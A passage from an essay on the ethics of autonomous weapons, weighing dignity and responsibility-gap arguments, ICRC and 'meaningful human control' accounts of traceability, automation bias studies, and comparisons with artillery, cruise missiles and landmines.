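Sparrow's fallback accepts that a relation exists between the commander and the soldier, and claims that it is a relation of disrespect. This argument too can be set out in steps:

1. Even when we kill our enemies, we must respect their humanity.
2. What counts as respect depends partly on the understandings that people in a society share.
3. People now widely understand killing by robot as a denial of the victim's worth, a way of treating him like vermin.
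4. So anyone who uses an autonomous weapon against people disrespects them, whatever she privately thinks of them.

Sparrow defends the second premise with the example of corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime, and it is wrong because it expresses contempt. Which acts count as mutilation varies between societies and may change with time, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental and changes much less. The argument still holds for the sleeping soldier, because he can be insulted without knowing it, as a corpse can.

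Defenders of the weapons object that the victim would die in exactly the same way whether the missile came from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow answers that if the autonomous system is merely the means by which the commander kills, as they also claim, then her weapon is the whole system and not just the missile. The question is then what it means for her to launch a machine that searches for people to kill.

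The third premise has much weaker support. Sparrow infers it from a survey that found strong public hostility to killer robots, and he argues that the most plausible interpretation is that people think using these weapons expresses contempt for those they kill. But people may instead fear that the machines will malfunction or turn on civilians. Someone can think a weapon is dangerous without thinking that its use insults enemy soldiers. A 2016 reply to Sparrow goes further and denies that using autonomous weapons conveys a different attitude from using accepted ones.

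It is also unclear whose understanding of dignity should count. The attacker's society might see a loitering munition as ordinary equipment, while the victim's society sees being killed by one as degrading. The Geneva Conventions suggest an answer, since they require armies to bury enemy soldiers, where possible, according to the rites of their own religion. If the victims' customs also count when judging how they were killed, an army cannot rebut the charge that it violated their dignity just by pointing out that its own public doesn't object.

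A deeper problem is that conventions can change. Sparrow admits that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to these weapons, as they got used to artillery and submarines, and his argument would then no longer hold. He thinks outrage might instead grow, because people have reasons to keep a line between "us" and "them". Still, relying on convention has the odd implication that an army could make its weapons respectful by using them until nobody was shocked any more. Insults do sometimes lose their force with repetition. But a critic who says that the sleeping soldier suffered a grave wrong probably doesn't mean that an identical death in fifty years might be no wrong at all.

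Sparrow acknowledges that the conventional argument is much weaker than critics of the weapons would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty banning them as evil in themselves. He thinks governments can put a weapon in that category by agreement, strange as that may seem, because people once considered chemical weapons legitimate and changed their minds only after a long argument. He also thinks a ban need not wait until armies have tried the weapons, because he objects to their use, not their effects. The subtitle of his later essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, extends the subject from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations.

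### Whose dignity is at stake?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that any of this concerns the victims. In a passage that Lim quotes, he writes that a machine certainly cannot understand the value of human life, but that this makes no difference to people who would otherwise face manned bombers. According to Lim, Birnbacher can say this because he ties dignity to a person's experience of humiliation. On that view, the sleeping soldier suffered no indignity because he experienced nothing.

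Lim agrees that the dignity argument fails but rejects this way of defeating it. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man grows up unaware that his whole life is a television programme and the people around him are actors. Lim thinks the producers use and even humiliate Truman while he feels fine, so a person can suffer an indignity without noticing it. But the example doesn't show that the commander used or humiliated the soldier. The producers deceive Truman for years to entertain other people, which is obviously wrong. The critics still have to say what the commander did to the soldier that a drone pilot would not have done.

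Heyns argues that the harm starts before death. Living people who know that a machine may one day select them as targets suffer a loss of dignity now, even if it perhaps no longer matters to the dead what killed them. He says that people distinguish good deaths from bad ones, and the surgeon Atul Gawande has described a human life as a story in which the ending matters. Like Shany and Shereshevsky, Heyns also values the hope of a last-minute change of heart. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns admits that few targets can count on such mercy, but he argues that until now they could at least hope for it.

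Soldiers who live under the threat of autonomous weapons may well lose something valuable. But the man asleep in the vehicle had never heard of these weapons, so he had lost no hope. And if the wrong lay in what living soldiers know, an army could avoid it by keeping its weapons secret, which can't be what the critics want. The loss of hope helps explain why a world full of autonomous weapons might be a bleaker place, but it is a weaker explanation of why this man's death wronged him.

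Like Shany and Shereshevsky, Heyns thinks that the side using the weapons may lose dignity too, because that side gives up moral choices. The soldier's ignorance makes no difference to this argument. But if the commander has degraded only herself, the soldier has no complaint against her. This version therefore leaves out the claim that many critics care about most, that the victim is the one wronged.

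### A standard of basic respect

The British robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey reviewed these disputes in a 2019 paper and advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. She accepts that the weapons offend dignity in some senses of the word, but so do other weapons and technologies. She recommends combining dignity with objections about the law, human control and the risk of war. This is sensible advice for a campaign, but it doesn't settle whether the sleeping soldier was wronged. The weapon identified his vehicle correctly and harmed no civilian, and any complaint he has is the same whether or not such weapons make wars more likely.

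The philosopher Leonard Kahn proposes a standard for respecting dignity in "Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity", a 2022 paper included in the collection *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023). In his view, critics have looked for a feature that all autonomous weapons share and that always offends dignity, but have not agreed on one. He instead sets out what basic respect for dignity requires of any act in a just war: it must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, not harm non-combatants intentionally, and keep incidental harm to them as low as possible. Kahn leaves open whether autonomous weapons can meet this standard and in what conditions. If they can, dignity gives governments a reason to restrict them but not to ban them all.

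One advantage of Kahn's standard is that a commander can check whether an attack meets its conditions, whereas she may not know how to check whether she stands in the right relation to a stranger. But most of the conditions protect civilians, and only military necessity protects the soldier in the vehicle. A follower of Nagel will say that an attack can be necessary and still show no regard for the person it kills. Kahn could answer that this is a standard of *basic* respect, and that many human soldiers offer their enemies no more.

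Even this modest standard requires the user to make a judgment that the weapon cannot make. Suppose the enemy had called off the advance twenty minutes after the launch, and the vehicle was crossing the valley on its way home. It would still fit the target profile and still be a lawful target. A soldier watching from the ridge could consider at that moment whether destroying it was necessary, but the commander would have had to decide that before she launched the weapon.

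## When a death can be traced to a human intention

The commander launched the munition to stop an advance. By the time it struck, the advance had ended and the vehicle it hit was on its way home, so her reason for launching it no longer applied. The vehicle's shape, heat signature and speed triggered the weapon, which explains why these particular men died but doesn't give a reason for killing them at that moment.

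The ICRC based much of its 2018 case for human control on this difference between a causal explanation and a justification. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Humans are responsible for decisions to use force, and they cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.
2. To live up to it, a person must be able to justify an attack and not merely explain what caused it.
3. A person can justify an attack in this way only if it follows closely from what he or she intended.
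4. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when, and this uncertainty weakens the link between intention and attack.
5. So people may use such weapons, if at all, only within limits that keep the connection "sufficiently direct and close".

According to the ICRC, there must be a direct connection between the user's reasons for activating the weapon in the specific circumstances and the consequences of the resulting attack. It isn't enough that humans developed, deployed and activated the weapon. The ICRC leaves open how close this connection must be and what form it must take. Some people doubt that anyone could find the exact point at which humans lose their agency. They would rather agree on a minimum level of human control and then work out how to secure it, for example through supervision, predictable technology, and limits on targets, area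 and time.

The ICRC treats predictability and reliability as ways of connecting a user's intention to the outcome, because she can hardly intend what she cannot foresee. But it does not think they are sufficient. A weapon might attack combatants with perfect reliability even though nobody had a reason to attack those particular combatants in those circumstances.

### Cause, accountability, intention and justification

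People who say that a human is "behind" an attack may mean any of four things:

- A causal chain leads back to a human. Engineers built the weapon and an officer launched it. This is true of every weapon, even one that malfunctions, so it establishes very little.
- Someone is legally accountable. A government could make commanders answer for whatever their weapons do. Victims would then have someone to take to court, but she might not have intended or foreseen the attack.
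- A human intended the attack, either as a strike on this target or as one of the strikes that a general plan allowed for.
- Someone has a justification for the attack, meaning a good reason for striking this target in these circumstances.

The attack on the retreating vehicle had a human cause, an accountable commander and an intention to destroy vehicles of that type, but nobody had considered whether destroying this one was justified. There might have been a good reason to destroy it, since its crew could have returned the next day, but in that case the attack was justified only by luck.

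A human can intend a killing without being justified in it. A drone pilot who kills a farmer out of spite, for example, has a specific intention but no justification. Traceability, which the ICRC's argument seems to require, combines intention and justification because a human must be able to explain and justify the attack by what he or she understood and intended.

Legal accountability is the easiest of the four to arrange, and governments may be tempted to stop there. The ICRC thinks making the commander legally responsible solves only part of the problem, and notes doubts about whether a court could convict someone who lacked the necessary knowledge or intent. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) likewise warns that holding people responsible for what they could not control may be unfair as well as hard to enforce in court.

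### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that if a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, there may be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible for what it does. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has made no targeting error, and has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

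Programmers who warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets may not be to blame when it does. If it also learns from experience, it will do things they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander seems more responsible than the programmers, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target, but if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, she would be punished for choices she did not control. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent.

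Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commander's control but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks people owe their enemies at least enough respect that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were.

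The responsibility gap exists only if the weapon makes choices that are no longer the commander's. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons, like artillery, still leave those choices with the commander. His comparison with child soldiers may also support the opposite conclusion. If an officer sent armed children into a village and they shot the villagers, most people would blame her for the deaths because she had sent fighters she could not control. A commander who launches a weapon without being able to foresee what it will attack seems responsible for the same reason.

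But this reply doesn't answer all of Sparrow's argument. If the commander was reckless, the relatives know who is to blame but not why their son died, because "I took a risk and he was the one it killed" is not a reason for killing him. She could give them a reason only if she had an intention that covered him.

### Can a general intention be enough?

The commander in the valley had only a general intention, and the ICRC points out that a narrower target profile would not have changed this. A user who specifies a certain type of armoured vehicle still has not chosen one vehicle "at the corner of that street" to attack now. Arguably, according to the ICRC, the user therefore does not apply her intent to each specific attack.

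If every attack needed a specific intention, no autonomous weapon could be acceptable, because the absence of such an intention is part of what makes a weapon autonomous. Some critics accept that conclusion. But the ICRC says that the need for a close connection "does not necessarily exclude autonomy in weapon systems". That position makes sense only if a general intention is sometimes enough.

In ordinary life it often is. Suppose a doctor sets an automatic pump to give a diabetic patient insulin whenever his blood sugar rises above a certain level. She doesn't know when the pump will next release a dose. But if someone asks why the patient received insulin at three in the morning, she can give the reason she had from the start, which is that his blood sugar was too high. Her general intention covers that dose because the reason behind it applies to that dose. If the sensor fails and the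 pump releases insulin when his blood sugar is low, the setting still explains what happened, but the doctor's reason no longer justifies it. (The patient has agreed to the pump and benefits from it, so the example doesn't show that anyone may *kill* people in this way.)

Soldiers act on general intentions too. An officer may order her platoon to fire on any vehicle that crosses a bridge, without knowing which vehicles will come. If an ambulance appears, the soldiers can see that she didn't mean to include it. An autonomous weapon cannot correct its instructions by working out what its user meant, so the user's general intention has to be right in advance about every case that might arise.

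An attack can go wrong because the target profile is too broad and matches a tractor as well as a troop carrier. It can also go wrong when the profile picks out the right vehicles but there is no longer a reason to attack them, as happened when the enemy turned back.

Asaro would still object that nobody made a decision about the particular man who died. But an infantryman who shoots at a uniform doesn't make a decision about a particular man either, so it is more plausible to require only that the reason for attacking a class of targets really apply to the person who dies. Even when it does, acting on a general intention still has the drawback that the chance of mercy is lost.

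### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in more detail what connects a person to the actions of a machine. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to, so the process behind his behaviour doesn't respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed woman's behaviour may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

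Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which humans act. They propose two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats often use without defining it:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons.
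- Tracing: at least one human who helps to design or use the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

Tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. It concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were correct, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a weapon might hit only enemy vehicles because they all happen to be driving without lights, and then attack any civilian vehicle that does the same.

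Tracking also requires the weapon to respond to changes in its user's reasons. The munition in the valley failed this test because it struck the vehicle after the enemy turned back, just as it would have if the enemy had kept advancing.

Under tracing, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of control they had earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon can be responsible for an attack that begins long after her last decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject Asaro's view that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

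They also disagree with Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. They object that a commander could follow the procedures without really understanding her weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. Besides considering its range, accuracy and explosive power, she would have to judge whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needed, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy might tamper with its software.

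Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap that can arise without an intelligent machine. The programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. This gap is more worrying than Sparrow's because it could arise with quite simple weapons and ordinary officers. It is also easier to close, through better training and clearer duties.

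Control in this sense does not make an attack right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both conditions may be met when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack, since the weapon does what she wants and she knows what she is doing. On their account, a system can also track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of those of its user. So meeting the tracking and tracing conditions can establish that an attack was under human control, but not that anyone could justify it to the victim.

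### Four working conditions

Combining the ICRC's demand for a justification with tracking and tracing yields four conditions for traceability. They are a synthesis, and neither source lists them in this form. An attack by an autonomous weapon is traceable to its user if:

1. she understands what the weapon will attack, including what else might match its target profile;
2. she has a reason for attacking that covers every target the weapon may select;
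3. that reason still holds at the moment of the attack; and
4. she can stop the attack if the reason lapses, or the operating window is too short for anything relevant to change.

The need for understanding comes from tracing, and the need for a reason that covers every target comes from the ICRC's distinction between explaining an attack and justifying it. The other two conditions apply the idea of tracking to the time after activation. The user must have been able to stop the weapon, even if her reason still holds when it strikes. If she sends out a weapon for a week and cannot recall it, her reason may happen to hold on the sixth day, but her judgement did nothing to ensure that it would.

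The same person has to meet all four conditions, or there will again be a gap between knowledgeable programmers and responsible commanders. That person has to be the user. In a blog post about its 2018 report, the ICRC wrote that what matters is the intent of the person activating the weapon. An engineer may know far more about the sensors, but has no reason for attacking a particular place at a particular time.

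The user does not need to know how the software works, just as an airline pilot does not need to know how to build a collision-avoidance system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that pilots rely on designers, inspectors and mechanics. But they think users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A commander who relies only on a sales brochure does not understand what her weapon will attack.

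No weapon is completely reliable, and the conditions cannot require it to be. They concern the targets a weapon will select when it works as designed, and the user also needs good evidence about how often it fails. A similar allowance applies to bad luck. If the enemy had given no sign of turning back, the commander may not be to blame for launching the munition, any more than a rifleman is to blame for firing half a second before his enemy raises his hands. But the men in the retreating vehicle still died for a reason that no longer applied. With a radio link and an observer on the ridge, the commander could have called off the attack.

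Legal accountability is not one of the four conditions because it works better as a result of meeting them. If a commander meets all four, a court or a dead soldier's family can fairly ask for her reasons, and she will have some to give. If she had no reasons, making her legally accountable would not supply them.

### Approving targets in seconds

An operator might use software that shows him one proposed target after another. He has a few seconds to look at each location and a confidence score before he presses a button to approve the strike. He is not using an autonomous weapon, because he approves every attack. He also has the specific intention that the commander in the valley lacked, since he means to strike this building now. If a human decision about each target were all that mattered, his attacks would be acceptable and the commander's would not.

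He meets the four conditions less well than she does. He knows where the missile will land but hardly anything about who is there. His only reason for attacking is that the software proposed the target. That could be a respectable reason if he knew how often the software was right and about what kinds of people, but it would then apply to every proposal, and his approval would add nothing. He can stop the attack, but a few seconds is too little time to find a reason to.

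Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore deny that a human's presence is enough for control. They quote Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who describe someone merely pushing a button "in a reflex when a light goes on". The ICRC also warns that people's decisions become less meaningful when they rely too heavily on a computer's output, especially if they don't check that output against other information. Sparrow saw the problem in 2007, in research on cockpit displays that would use software to mark aircraft as friend or foe. If a pilot fires because of a misleading icon, it is unclear whether he is responsible for the mistake.

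An essay in The Strategy Bridge is more favourable to the operator. It argues that people who decide to kill, or who act on a computer's advice, still respect those they affect, even though a machine mediates the relationship. That is plausible if they examine the advice. But an operator with only a few seconds knows almost nothing about the person he is supposed to respect. Shany and Shereshevsky would say that he keeps his moral agency because he could refuse, and they may be right, but he may still have no good reason to approve.

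Critics often expect operators to approve too much because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. The ICRC also mentions a "moral buffer", in which an operator treats the machine as a legitimate authority and shifts responsibility onto it. Better software may not help, since a review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

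*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers are prone to automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in an online experiment. The study compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. This comparison group came from an earlier run of the same experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

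Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

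To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Using a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups, they predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was supposedly well tested, but about as often for an AI as for a human.

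The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the same rounds, and treats this as a sign of algorithm aversion, or excessive distrust of computers. That figure is hard to believe, because only about half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

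The results suggest that automation bias is not inevitable and that training may reduce it, though the study cannot show that training caused the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Participants also had the advantage of forming their own view of each aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas the operator at his screen sees the software's proposal first and may never form his own.

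Another study found the opposite of automation bias. "Black Box Warfare", whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real system for choosing targets. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, they distrusted it less and evaluated them more thoughtfully. An experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a real campaign, but these results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests.

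Even so, the operator's main problem is that he has no reason of his own for the attack, rather than a psychological bias. A perfectly calibrated person with five seconds and a confidence score would still not know why the people in the building should die. More time, more information and a duty to judge independently could give him such a reason. Without them, anyone seeking a justification has to look further up the chain of command.

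Israel's army used a program called Lavender to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted. If so, the important human decision was choosing those levels.

Suppose a commander orders her staff to approve strikes on everyone such a program rates above a certain score. She has formed a general intention to attack whoever scores that highly, and pressing a button for each name does not make her staff turn it into thousands of specific intentions. To justify the strikes, she would have to know what kinds of people receive high scores and have a reason for attacking all of them. A man who bought a fighter's old phone might score as highly as the fighter, and her reason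 for attacking fighters would not cover him.

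## Whether artillery, cruise missiles and mines fail the same test

A gunner ten kilometres behind the front receives coordinates by radio and fires a shell. He does not see it land, and he will never know who was standing there. Bomber crews have killed in much the same way for over a century. If every killing requires a human decision about the person who dies, much of the killing in modern war failed that requirement long before loitering munitions existed. Defenders of autonomous weapons conclude that the requirement is too broad, because it would also rule out artillery, which few of their opponents want to abolish.

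Scharre makes the related point that autonomous weapons do not kill people in any fundamentally new way. The Strategy Bridge replies that the objection is about the respect moral agents owe each other, not about whether the death is more horrible. That is a fair account of the objection, but critics still have to explain how a gunner, who is also a moral agent, respects people he never sees.

### An illusory distinction?

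Sparrow's argument from respect depends on a contrast between accepted weapons and autonomous ones, which supposedly convey contempt for the enemy or fail to convey respect. In a 2016 reply to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call this distinction illusory and conclude that it cannot support a moral difference. They also doubt that a machine's lack of understanding matters much, since programs such as AlphaGo outperform people at Go whether or not the programs understand what they are doing. But this shows only that a machine might choose targets well, and a critic who cares about respect can accept that and still object.

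Their main claim is harder to answer, partly because Sparrow had already given examples that support it. People who use cruise missiles and mines don't know whom they will kill either. With a mine, the victim's identity is also undetermined, since it depends on who later steps in the wrong place. Missiles are somewhat similar, because the target building is determined at launch but who will be inside when the missile arrives may not be. Sparrow accepted that rejecting autonomous weapons for either reason might appear illogical as long as people tolerate the older ones.

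But if two weapons share a feature, it counts equally against both or against neither, and the comparison alone cannot show which. Sparrow noted that many people already feel uneasy about anonymous long-range killing, perhaps especially about mines, and that the comparison might make them more uncomfortable with these weapons rather than less uncomfortable with autonomous ones.

### What soldiers concede to their enemies

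Jenkins and Purves themselves later looked for a real difference between autonomous weapons and artillery, cruise missiles and mines, in a paper with Skerker. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* starts from the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war may attack each other under the same rules, whichever side has the better cause.

Skerker and colleagues explain the doctrine by comparing soldiers with police. When foreign police officers give a tourist lawful orders, they do not violate her rights, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions that protect other people, abroad as well as at home. Similarly, a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who are protecting their own people and following the rules. In return, he may attack them. He never expressly agreed to this, but they think it comes with the role he took on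 when he enlisted. He has not given up his right to life altogether, since then anyone would be allowed to kill him.

Their argument against autonomous weapons builds on this exchange:

1. A soldier gives up his right only to beings that can have duties, because having a permission includes being able to judge whether to use it.
2. A machine cannot have duties. It might follow moral rules, but it could not understand why they matter, since it has no life of its own to value and no death to fear.
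3. A soldier with permission to attack cannot pass it on to something that could not have received it directly. A client who shows her accountant private papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm.
4. So a commander who leaves the targeting of enemy soldiers to a machine breaks the terms on which soldiers may kill each other, and violates the rights of those who die.

The objection does not apply to guns and missiles because the soldier does the targeting, however far the weapon travels. An officer who launches a missile from a submarine can still think about how serious his action is, and he knows the enemy could do the same to him and his fellow citizens.

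One advantage of this argument is that it explains why a soldier who obeys his sergeant without thinking differs from a munition. The soldier can act on moral reasons, whether or not he does. The argument also identifies who has a complaint and against whom. According to Skerker and colleagues, a soldier wounded by an enemy rifleman has no grounds for resentment, but one wounded by a robot can reasonably resent the officer who sent it.

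The weak point in Skerker and colleagues' objection is its assumption that the machine does the targeting. An anonymous referee argued that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is only a tool its user kills with. If a weapon is sophisticated enough to follow them, the referee added, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their right not to be targeted by it, as they do with each other. Skerker and colleagues concede the point about simple weapons, so their objection does not apply to those. On sophisticated weapons, they reply that soldiers often break the rules because they mistake a camera for a gun or react a moment too late. A machine could avoid such mistakes, and so follow the rules as well as soldiers do, without understanding any moral reason.

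This answer shows that a machine could obey the rules without being a moral agent, but not that the machine, rather than the commander, would then be the one targeting people. A better guidance system also reduces errors of identification and timing, and nobody thinks this makes the missile the attacker. The philosopher Michael Robillard argues that even an advanced weapon only carries out conditional instructions that people gave it beforehand, so its designers are responsible. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers stand in a moral relation to the people who use weapons, not to those who design them. Otherwise an elderly engineer would be a legitimate target for anyone threatened by an aircraft he designed thirty years earlier. That is a good reason to focus on the user, but it also makes it more natural to call the user the attacker.

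The account also has some strange implications. A soldier who steps on a mine would have no complaint of this kind, because a mine is about as simple as a weapon can be, but a soldier killed by a machine that first checked that he was armed and had not surrendered would have one. And since Skerker and colleagues hold that sadistic killers cannot have the relevant duties, a sadist who followed every rule of war would violate the rights of every enemy soldier he shot.

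Skerker and colleagues also do not try to convince people, including many philosophers, who reject the moral equality of combatants. They aim to explain why so many people find autonomous weapons grotesque, and they may well have succeeded. One of the three admits that he finds death by robot no worse than death at the hands of a terrorist. Their argument describes what would be wrong if a machine ever took over targeting from its user, but it does not distinguish the autonomous weapons armies now have from the weapons people accept.

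Skerker and colleagues also suggest a more useful way to compare weapons, old or new, which is to ask what about the victim led to the attack. On their reading of Nagel, an attacker respects someone by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or his presence in a certain area.

### Three older weapons

Traceability requires that the user understand what the weapon will attack and have a reason for attacking that covers every target and still holds when the weapon strikes. The user must also be able to stop the weapon, unless it strikes too soon for anything relevant to change. These requirements don't depend on software, so the same test applies to older weapons.

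Suppose an officer fires a cruise missile at an ammunition depot a thousand kilometres away, and the flight takes more than an hour. She doesn't know the guards' names, but she chose the depot, and her reason for destroying it also applies to them. The ICRC distinguishes such missiles from autonomous weapons because the user intends to hit a specific target at a specific time, however long the flight.

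The length of the delay matters only because of what can change in that time. A ceasefire might begin, or refugees might take shelter in the depot. Some cruise missiles let their users deactivate them in flight. If hers does not, she must judge before launch whether anything important is likely to change at one known place within an hour, which is manageable when the target is a depot. If she were aiming at a man in a café, an hour would be far too long, since he could leave and someone else could take his table.

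Some cruise missiles can already select, within limits, between several targets on a list, as Sparrow noted in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs. If officers compiled the list and had a good reason for destroying each target on it, a strike on any of those targets is still traceable to the officers. If the list contained only types of target, such as any radar of a certain make, it would be a target profile and the missile would be an autonomous weapon.

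An artillery barrage is much less precise. An observer reports that an enemy company is digging in, and a battery shells the whole one-kilometre grid square for five minutes. The shells kill whoever is close enough, without selecting anyone, so the officer in command needs a reason for attacking that applies to everyone she means to hit. She has one if the square contains only trenches and soldiers. If there are farmhouses in one corner, she has no reason to kill the farmers, and can justify their deaths, if at all, only as incidental harm proportionate to the military advantage. There is little time for her reason to stop applying, because each shell lands within a minute or two of being fired and she can order the battery to stop.

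The same guns can fail the test when an army uses them differently. Armies have shelled crossroads at irregular intervals through the night, without observers, to harass anyone who passed. The officer in charge has a reason to keep the enemy off the road, but she cannot know whether the next shell will hit a supply lorry or a family in a cart. Bomber crews who attacked whole districts of cities in the Second World War had no reason that applied to the people asleep there. Since 1977, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions has prohibited one form of such attacks, bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target.

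An anti-personnel mine does worse on this test than artillery or a cruise missile. Unlike many future users of AI-based weapons, the soldier who lays it understands exactly how it works. She also knows that anyone who treads on it could set it off. But she laid it to stop enemy infantry, which gives her no reason to attack a shepherd or a medic. When the front moves on, she no longer has a reason to attack anyone who walks there, yet the mine stays active. As the ICRC notes, mines have no off switch and remain dangerous indefinitely unless they contain a mechanism that destroys or disables them, which may itself fail.

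The US Defense Department's manual calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons because a person or vehicle sets them off, "rather than … the decision of the operator". A mine has a simple sensor, such as a pressure plate, and its target profile consists only of weight. It operates over a patch of ground with no time limit. Some experts reserve "autonomous" for weapons that choose between targets, which excludes mines because they only explode or don't. The ICRC sees no clear technical line between the two, and suggests that laying a mine could count as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill. Traceability doesn't depend on such a line either. A mine fails the test without any complex software, so complexity cannot be the only thing that separates a user's reasons from the deaths she causes.

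A simpler example shows that the problem is leaving the choice of victim to a later trigger, not distance or delay. A soldier shoots a sentry from fifty metres away. If he had instead fired a missile from a thousand kilometres away, and the sentry was still at his post when it hit an hour later, the soldier's reason for killing him would still apply. Now suppose the soldier ties his rifle to a door handle so that it fires at whoever opens the door, and waits in the next room. Ten seconds later, a child opens it. Despite the short distance and delay, the soldier had no reason to kill the child.

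A death can still be linked to a human reason when the weapon is triggered later. If only enemy soldiers could reach the door, the soldier's reason for rigging it would apply to whoever opened it. The link breaks when the trigger responds to something too loosely related to the reason for attacking, such as a footstep or the turn of a handle. A munition with a narrow target profile might therefore pass a test that a mine fails, even though both are autonomous weapons.

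### What the ban on mines shows

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It binds 162 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Critics of autonomous weapons might read it as a general agreement that killing with a weapon that is triggered later is wrong. The treaty's definition gives this reading some support, since it covers mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The treaty prohibits a mine with a tripwire, but not the same device when a soldier watches for the enemy and fires it with a switch.

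However, campaigners and governments mostly gave other reasons for the ban. In the debates that led to it, the ICRC condemned the "landmine carnage" and described mines as weapons that strike blindly and harm civilians. Mines also drive people from their homes and stop them from farming their land, as Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) explains. In 2025, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, more than in any other year since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the victims whose status was known, Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reported.

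The treaty also leaves out anti-vehicle mines, although they kill with no more human decision than anti-personnel mines do. If the negotiators had objected mainly to the lack of a human decision, they would have had the same reason to ban both kinds. They could support the ban without claiming that a mine wrongs an enemy soldier in a way that a shell does not.

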